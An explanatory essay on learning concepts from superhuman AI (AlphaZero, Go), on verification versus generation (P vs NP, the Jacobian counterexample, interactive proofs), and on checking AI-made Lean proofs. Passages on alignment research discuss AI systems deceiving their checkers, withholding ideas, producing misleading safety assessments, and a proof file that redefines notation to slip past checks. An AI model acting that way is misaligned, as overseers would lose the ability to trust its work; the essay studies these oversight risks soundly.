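Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible lines of play and chooses one. Schut and colleagues assume that there is usually a reason for the choice. The chosen line may increase something useful, such as the activity of White's pieces, or avoid something harmful, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers left out cases where two lines were about equally good, because the choice between them is arbitrary.

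They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that would separate the preferred line from a rejected one. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for its activations after t moves of the rejected line. Multiplying each number in v by the matching activation and adding up the results gives a score, written v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. The task is to

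minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line. In words, the concept must be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. For a concept that AlphaZero is trying to avoid, the inequality points the other way.

The expression ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Making it small pushes most of these numbers to zero, so that the concept depends on as few activations as possible. Schut and colleagues minimize it to meet their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. Setting every number in v to zero solves the formula as written, so a working version must require the preferred line to score higher by some margin.

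Suppose the network had only three activations, with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) in the rejected one. Then v = (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so it separates the lines using only the middle activation. One of the AlphaZero layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, and a great many choices of v would separate a single pair of lines. They therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points, because fewer choices of v separate it from all of them.

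They also chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. Their disagreements were likely to involve something the program had learned late, and so something fairly advanced.

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the space of activations. Researchers have found many familiar concepts this way in other networks, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complicated form.

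### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Most candidates found this way are of no use. Players already know some of them, and others fit just one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another program could learn each candidate. They collected prototypes, positions in which the candidate separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others.

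During this training, the student adjusted its settings to reduce

Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)),

a sum over the training positions x. Here πₜ(x) is the set of probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible moves, πₛ(x) is the student's set, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student was learning to spread its bets over the moves as the teacher does. No one gave it a description of the concept.

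For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. Fifty rounds of training on a small set of prototypes improved its play on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play would have. This test of teachability eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The result is harder to interpret because students trained on prototypes did better even on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may be unusually instructive examples of strong chess, which would make it less clear that the students had learned one particular concept.

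The remaining candidates might still have been familiar to people. To check, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. They could not settle the question by describing each concept in English and asking players whether they knew it, because any description uses existing words and makes the concept sound familiar.

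They first compared the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover, for human games and AlphaZero's games. In one of the network's later layers, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In the layer that proposes moves, it was 6,544 for the human games and 6,771 for AlphaZero's. The positions themselves had nearly the same rank, 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's, so the gap does not come from AlphaZero reaching a greater variety of positions. The gap is only 3% to 5%, but it suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something missing from human ones.

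They then gave each concept a novelty score. They tried to rebuild v by adding together basic directions from the human games, and again using the same number of basic directions from AlphaZero's games. If uʰ stands for the human directions and uᵃ for AlphaZero's, the score is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuʰᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵃᵢ‖²,

where β and γ are the amounts of each direction that give the best fit. Each half of the formula measures how much of v is left over. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Of every thousand original candidates, about 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

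This is a sensible way to avoid arguments about wording, but it estimates what people know from what they play, as represented in AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game, and the score would still count that idea as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, each of whom had won a classical, blitz or women's world championship. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The player then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers chose at random which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

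All four did better on the later puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which matches 7 out of 16. Either way, this player solved just one more puzzle than before.

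One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. White has a bishop to develop on its ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural choice that helps to control the center. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn stands on h6.

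The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange pieces on d4, and White's queen captures there. Black's knight then moves to g4, so the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, which beginners learn is worth about nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White still has the better position because the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king. If that pawn had stayed on its starting square, White would be losing.

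Strong players already know about provoking a weakness, and they know that a queen is sometimes worth giving up. The grandmaster was surprised to see these ideas used together in this kind of position, and for a long-term advantage rather than an immediate win. Schut and colleagues give a second puzzle for the same concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterward.

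It is hard to tell what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that in both, White exploits the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends while improving the placement of its own pieces, but much strong chess fits that description. They also say that their explanations may not capture the concept fully. When they mapped how their new concepts relate to named ones, they linked this one to "space", meaning how much of the board a side controls, which helps to place the concept but does not define it.

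### How much did the grandmasters learn?

The improvement is unlikely to be pure luck. The players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. If the puzzles had been equally hard and the results independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only two or three times in a hundred. But those assumptions are generous, because the puzzles varied in difficulty and each player attempted at least two dozen of them.

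Schut and colleagues report that scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far the average might be off) of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and no set of 13 whole-number changes that fits the published counts has a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven, which still favors real improvement, but not overwhelmingly.

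A more serious problem is that the grandmaster study had no control group. When Schut and colleagues trained the student program, they compared prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not do this with the grandmasters, so we don't know how much the players would have improved after studying any dozen of AlphaZero's moves. After seeing several strange solutions in a row, a player may start to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think top players are less prone to it because they look for hidden ideas anyway. They may be right, but the easiest way to find out would be to give some players random positions and see whether they improve as much.

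An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but it gives players no credit for finding a different move of equal strength. Players could also get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without getting better at chess. A different strong program could have rated the strength of each move the players chose.

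The study also can't show whether a concept is teachable in general, because it had only four players, each with their own set of concepts. If a player failed to learn one, the concept might have been too hard, or the player might have performed poorly that day. Schut and colleagues deliberately varied the concepts because they didn't know in advance which ones people could learn, and they describe the result only as a proof of concept.

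The study comes close to Michie's test for an ultra-strong learner, which is whether people can apply what a machine has taught them to new problems. The players did this, but it is unclear whether they had learned separate concepts or a general feel for AlphaZero's style. Either way, they built this knowledge from ideas they already had, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that the human mind might be unable to form.

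### What happened to professional Go

There is much more evidence from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move would have given a 52% chance and the player's move gave 49%, the player had lost three percentage points.

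By this measure, professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore.

A well-known example from Go is invading a corner at the 3–3 point early in the game. Teachers used to advise against this because the invader gains a small, safe territory while the opponent builds a strong position facing the rest of the board. Programs played it anyway, and professionals took it up. They had always understood both sides of this trade, but they changed their opinion of which side was worth more. This fits Schut and colleagues' conjecture that people miss good ideas because they have learned not to consider them in certain positions.

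The Go study covers millions of moves from real games, while the chess study used about a hundred puzzles. But the Go study provides less evidence of how players learned, because professionals could memorize a program's openings without understanding them. Choi and colleagues, who studied the years around the public release of such programs, found the greatest improvement early in the game, where memorizing helps most. They also found that younger players gained more than older ones, which could reflect either memorization or understanding. Like the chess study, the Go study used a program to evaluate moves. This is usually reliable, but researchers have found a strategy that amateurs can learn and that beats even superhuman Go programs.

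### New words and machine teachers

Neither group of players had names for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues think names would help, and propose inventing new words for machine concepts, partly for convenience. Anyone can describe a house without the word "house", but doing so every time would make conversation very slow, and nobody could form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". Similarly, chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin".

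A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be needed, while a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues place their proposal between two common ways of studying a network. Tracing every calculation gives too much detail to remember, and testing only the network's answers gives too little to explain them.

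A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. Their method adds a new word and adjusts only that word's numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the model responds to the word in the intended way. They created one word that controls the length of an answer and another that produces more varied answers, both of which teach the model human concepts. To learn a concept from the model, they made a word for what the model itself treats as a good answer, and used it to see which answers the model favors.

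This is a neat way to refer to a concept, but people also need to understand what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and add that a new word works only if the learner is able to grasp the concept. Otherwise the word would be no more help than McGinn's P.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues taught a model a new word from examples, asked it what the word meant, and then put the explanation into a fresh prompt in place of the word. If the model behaved the same way, the explanation had captured at least some of the word's meaning. This tests whether an explanation works, which is more useful than asking whether it sounds right. But some of the explanations that worked made no sense to people, even though they were in plain English. For a word that meant giving very short answers, one synonym the model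 offered was "lack", and asking for a "lack" answer did produce short ones. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms.

The other proposal is to have the machine do the teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim and colleagues suggest that a language model could hold a long conversation with a person, work out what they already know, and adapt its explanations to that. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why the bishop should go to g5, so they had to work out the reasons from its moves alone. A model that could answer questions might have detected, for example, that a player understood the queen sacrifice but had missed the importance of the pawn on h6.

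Such a teacher would be hard to evaluate. Each student asks different questions and so gets a different lesson, which makes it difficult to tell whether a good result is due to the method or the student. Kim and colleagues also warn that the approach is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive, because it depends on the model's cooperation. Chess avoids much of this difficulty because a student can test the idea in a game against a strong opponent.

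## When is checking an idea easier than inventing it?

Some answers in mathematics are even easier to test than an idea in chess. Confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions to reach 83.

The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took. A solver might find the pair by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or just by guessing. The checker does not need to know how the solver found the pair, or to trust the solver.

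Checking an answer can take far less effort than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible even though confirming the right answer takes a split second. Wei gives more familiar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku that takes a long time to solve can be checked almost instantly, and anyone can quickly see whether a site like Instagram works, though building it takes a team of engineers years.

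### Finding and checking in theory

Computer scientists study this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. The first, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a method whose steps grow as the cube of the length needs about a million steps, while a method whose steps double with every added symbol needs about 10³⁰.

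NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. More exactly, there must be a polynomial p and a polynomial-time checking program V such that, for every question x of the given type,

the answer to x is yes ⇔ V accepts (x, w) for some w of length at most p(|x|),

where w is the certificate and |x| is the length of x. If the answer is no, V rejects every w, so a dishonest solver has nothing to submit.

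The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding out whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). A list of their names would be a certificate, because a computer can check that all 44,850 pairs are friends. Finding the list is much harder, since even a thousand users can form more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so an efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for all.

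P lies inside NP, because a checker who can quickly work out the answer can ignore the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would mean that checking is easier than finding for some questions, but P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on December 3, 2026.

Recent results have moved expert opinion only slightly. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems in NP take exponential time in the worst case. He raised it by a point in November, when each company proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Finding solutions is therefore somewhat easier than experts had thought, but they still expect it to be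 harder than checking them.

Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that settles P versus NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". That forecast deserves some caution. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), he saw a "huge chasm" between the kind of problem AI had just solved and the Clay Millennium problems, which include P versus NP. Another problem on that list, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved five months later.

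A proof might also change less than people expect, because P and NP describe how work grows in the worst case. As Fortnow notes, P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use. Or P could differ from NP while existing programs solve most of the problems people care about.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, a certificate settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps can be reversed, such as doubling a number and adding 3. Squaring can't be reversed, because 3 and −3 both give 9.

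Calculus provides a test for whether a map is reversible near a given point. The test combines the map's rates of change at that point into one number, the Jacobian determinant. If the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. For squaring, the determinant is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map. This is not obvious, because a map can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall. For example, when you look straight down on a spiral parking ramp, two cars close together appear in different places, but two cars one floor apart can appear in the same place.

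Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced a counterexample on July 19 that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) takes its title from his social media post. The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

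C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A checker has to confirm two things. One is that the determinant is the same everywhere. This means working out nine rates of change, one for each of A, B and C with respect to each of x, y and z, and combining them. Every term that contains x, y or z cancels, which leaves −2. The other is that different points go to the same place. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle one, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

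A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

A high school student could do this part. The determinant takes longer by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a few lines of Mathematica code. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that somebody had checked it in the proof assistant Lean by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

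Finding the map was much harder than checking it, for reasons the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map has degree seven, meaning that its highest-degree terms multiply seven variables together, counting repeats. Its determinant could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip in arithmetic.) A searcher can adjust only 360 coefficients to satisfy them, 120 in each of the map's three polynomials. With so many more equations than unknowns, a brute-force search would almost certainly fail.

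Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to arrive at the map. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are products of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear expression, with the other two forming the quadratic. That is why three different inputs give the same output. Inputs close to each other still give different outputs, as long as the linear and quadratic expressions have no root in common. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear expression.

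The remaining step is to describe a suitable set of these pairs with three ordinary coordinates. Tao shows by calculation that this works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The people who checked the counterexample didn't need this geometric account. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check that the result is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." The counterexample leaves the conjecture open in two dimensions.

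### Questioning a stronger prover

Someone who could not expand the determinant could still test whether it is always −2 by computing it at random points. Suppose they pick each coordinate at random from a million whole numbers. If the determinant were not the constant −2, it would equal −2 at no more than 18 in every million such points, so a few results of −2 would convince almost anyone.

Random choices are even more useful when the checker can ask questions. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that may have far more and may lie. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a well-known example in 1986 about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them.

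Two graphs are the same up to relabelling if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but no renaming turns one into the other. Anyone can see this for six dots. For 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible renamings, far too many to try by hand. If two graphs are the same, the right renaming is a certificate. Suppose instead that the prover says they are different. The checker can test this as follows:

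1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker renames its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this with new coin flips and new random names.

If the graphs are different, a strong enough prover gets every answer right. If they are the same, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A lying prover therefore has a one-half chance of passing each round, and passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

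This works like a blind taste test of someone's claim that two brands of cola taste different. The person pouring can test the claim without tasting the difference or hearing it described. But the coin flips must stay secret from the prover, and a prover that fails may just be too weak to tell the graphs apart. Unlike the factors of 8,051, a record of the game is poor evidence for anyone else, because the two players could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

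In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Fortnow and others to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a checker can settle in polynomial time by questioning a prover in this way, with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as questions such as whether White can force a win within a set number of moves on an enormous chessboard. In principle, then, a beginner with a computer could question a prover and become nearly certain that White can win, without being able to follow the strategy.

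The proof turns such questions into claims about polynomials, and an important part of it is a way to check a huge sum. For example, the sum of x + xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1 is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. To justify this total, the prover adds up over y alone and sends the result, 3x. The checker confirms that 3x gives 0 + 3 = 3 over the two values of x, then picks a random x, say 5, for which 3x is 15. The prover now has to justify 15 as the total over y when x is 5, and sends 5 + 5y. The checker confirms that this gives 5 + 10 = 15 over the two values of y, then picks a random y, say 7, and works out x + xy directly. The result is 40, the same as 5 + 5y when y is 7.

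A prover that falsely claimed a total of 4 would have to send a different line in place of 3x. Two different lines cross at most once, so they would almost certainly have different values at a random x, and the prover would then have to justify another false total. The same would almost certainly happen in each later round, until the checker found the error by its own calculation. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds.

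Proposals for having AI systems debate each other draw on this result, but it applies only to questions that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and the prover may need far more computing power than any real machine has.

### Showing that nothing is missing

The Jacobian counterexample was quick to check because one example is enough to disprove a general claim. If the conjecture had been true, no number of examples would have proved it. Similarly, a list of 300 names can show that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works in every case where there is no such group.

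Some claims that something does not exist do have certificates. Since 83 and 97 are both prime, the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 also shows that no number between 1 and 83 divides 8,051. More generally, a proof is a certificate that proof assistants can check, but it may be very long. P ≠ NP is itself the claim that no efficient method exists for problems like finding the 300 friends. Fortnow thinks this makes it very hard to prove, because a proof must rule out every efficient method, including strange ones that do not search for friends at all. One reader replied that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem rules out infinitely many programs with a simple argument.

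In November 2026, OpenAI proved another claim of this kind, that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected a result like this to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

These claims all specify exactly what does not exist. But no program can test the claim that a framework leaves out nothing important until somebody defines "important".

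### Is checking generally easier?

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people put too much faith in checking because they generalize from problems in NP, where answers are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop.

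Another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, replied that a checker does not have to be able to judge every program. If someone asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one, they can reject it. Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. He also points out that people review papers more easily than they write them, and often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

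Sending work back helps only if checkers know when they have failed to understand something. Wentworth is more concerned about flawed work that looks fine, especially if its maker is trying to fool the checker. He thinks reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either.

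Software security is a more practical case. Visitors can see that a website works, but not that it is secure. A reviewer has to look everywhere, because an attacker needs only one weakness. Christiano accepts this, but notes that a weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for harmful programs that look innocent, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. AI systems could therefore help by searching for weaknesses. Another participant objected that finding and fixing one problem after another never shows that none are left.

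A missing concept is even harder to detect. Wentworth once looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He believes the lower figure instead measures how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating that measurement would keep giving the same result, so somebody has to think of the other explanation before anyone can test it. Wentworth could usually confirm an AI reviewer's claim that a paper had overlooked something like this, but he couldn't confirm a claim that it had overlooked nothing.

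The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had prompted this part of the discussion with *can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, but he is less confident about conceptual research, where experiments and formal methods help little and people can only think it over. He replied to Wentworth that every science has the problem of missing ideas, so it is no special reason for pessimism about alignment unless AI systems deliberately withhold ideas. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that some alignment research tasks are so hard to supervise that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive.

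One participant suggested a more modest standard, that an AI system should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. Researchers could test this on familiar subjects, where they know what a good answer includes. The standard is harder to apply to a framework that people could not have invented, because they may not know what it should include.

Wentworth extends his argument to everyday purchases in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects most things in his house to have flaws that he would have paid to avoid but did not know to look for, such as a desk setup that gives him a sore neck. He says he could not write down a test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values. A reader pointed out that this difficulty has nothing to do with computing power, because choosing a refrigerator is not a mathematical problem. Interactive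 proofs do not help with it either.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. Christiano's view is that checking is easier than making, not that checking is easy, and hardly anyone could build a better refrigerator from scratch. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that people's checks are good enough, which is the question Wentworth's examples address. If people could not have invented a framework, any check they can carry out is easier than inventing it, however weak the check. How much this matters depends on the use. A refrigerator with hidden flaws can still keep food cold, but Wentworth argues that if safety depends on even one property that people cannot check, their other checks will not be enough.

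### Which parts of a framework have certificates

A part of a framework has a certificate when there is an agreed and exact test for it. Examples, counterexamples and solutions to equations usually have short certificates. The certificate for a general theorem is a proof, which can run to millions of lines. A prediction about the physical world has no certificate, but an experiment can test it. No certificate can show that a framework's definitions capture what people had in mind, that the framework is worth adopting, or that it has no important gaps.

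Calculus had all of these parts. Its rules give 1/3 for the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. Anyone could check this by cutting the area into thin strips. Ten strips show that the area is between 0.285 and 0.385, and a thousand narrow this to between 0.3328 and 0.3339. The reasoning behind the rules was less sound. To find the slope of the same curve, mathematicians took a small number o, worked out ((x + o)² − x²)/o = 2x + o, and then set o to zero, which left 2x.

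Early calculus found the slope of x² by dividing its change by a small quantity o, which gave 2x + o, and then setting o to zero. In 1734, the philosopher George Berkeley objected that o cannot be zero, because mathematicians had just divided by it. Anyone who knew algebra could see that he had a point. But mathematicians had used calculus successfully for decades, and no calculation of areas or slopes would have revealed that it lacked a concept. The missing concept was the limit, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy put at the foundation of calculus in 1821. With a limit, o approaches zero without reaching it, and the slope is still 2x because 2x + o approaches 2x.

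## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and what does it leave to people?

On November 20, 2026, mathematicians received a certificate of about 17 million lines that proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made it with Claude. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check a proof this important. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on November 21, after one day, that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

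They could be this quick because computers did nearly all the checking. People mainly had to judge whether one short statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis is

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but in no obvious pattern. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for any x from 2,657 up is less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π. For a million, this limit is about 550.

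The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied this function for complex numbers. These have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The sum settles on a value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1.

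The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. All the other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis claims that this real part is always ½. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate of how many primes there are up to x. If a zero has real part a, its wave grows roughly like xᵃ, so the error stays close to √x only if no zero has a real part above ½.

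### Compiling the code

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one that an AI wrote: is the formal statement right, does the code compile, does the code prove that statement, and do independent programs accept the proof? The Lean and Mathlib communities used these as their criteria.

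Lean compiles the code by working through the source files and building the finished proof, which can be hard for a large project. The Xena Project post reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

The version of Lean also matters. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for newcomers, recommends setting up a project to record the exact versions of Lean and its libraries that it uses. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that when the site rechecked 26 of its own Lean files, two no longer compiled under the newest release.

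Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules, as Lean calls its files, compiled without an error on the day of the release. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate run at the University of Waterloo with the same outcome. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped to make the proof. Despite that connection, others don't have to take their word for the results, because both published what anyone needs to repeat the checks.

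### Matching the proof to the statement

A file can compile and still prove something other than what it seems to prove. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign between whole numbers mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is correct under that definition because 1 × 0 = 0. The standard checking tools of the time all passed this file, and the kernel made no mistake in accepting the proof.

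A tool called Comparator guards against this. Somebody writes the desired theorem in a separate challenge file, using only definitions that people already trust. Comparator then tests whether the submission proves exactly that theorem, even if the submission has changed the notation. For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge file used only Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

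Comparator also checks the proof's axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in a single line. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians use without question. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different expressions as the same object, as they do with ½ and 2/4. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, picks out a member of any collection that has one.

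Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists the conditions under which Comparator's verdict holds. These include that the submitted code cannot escape the sandbox it runs in, and that the kernel, or at least one of two kernels, is correct.

### When the kernel was wrong

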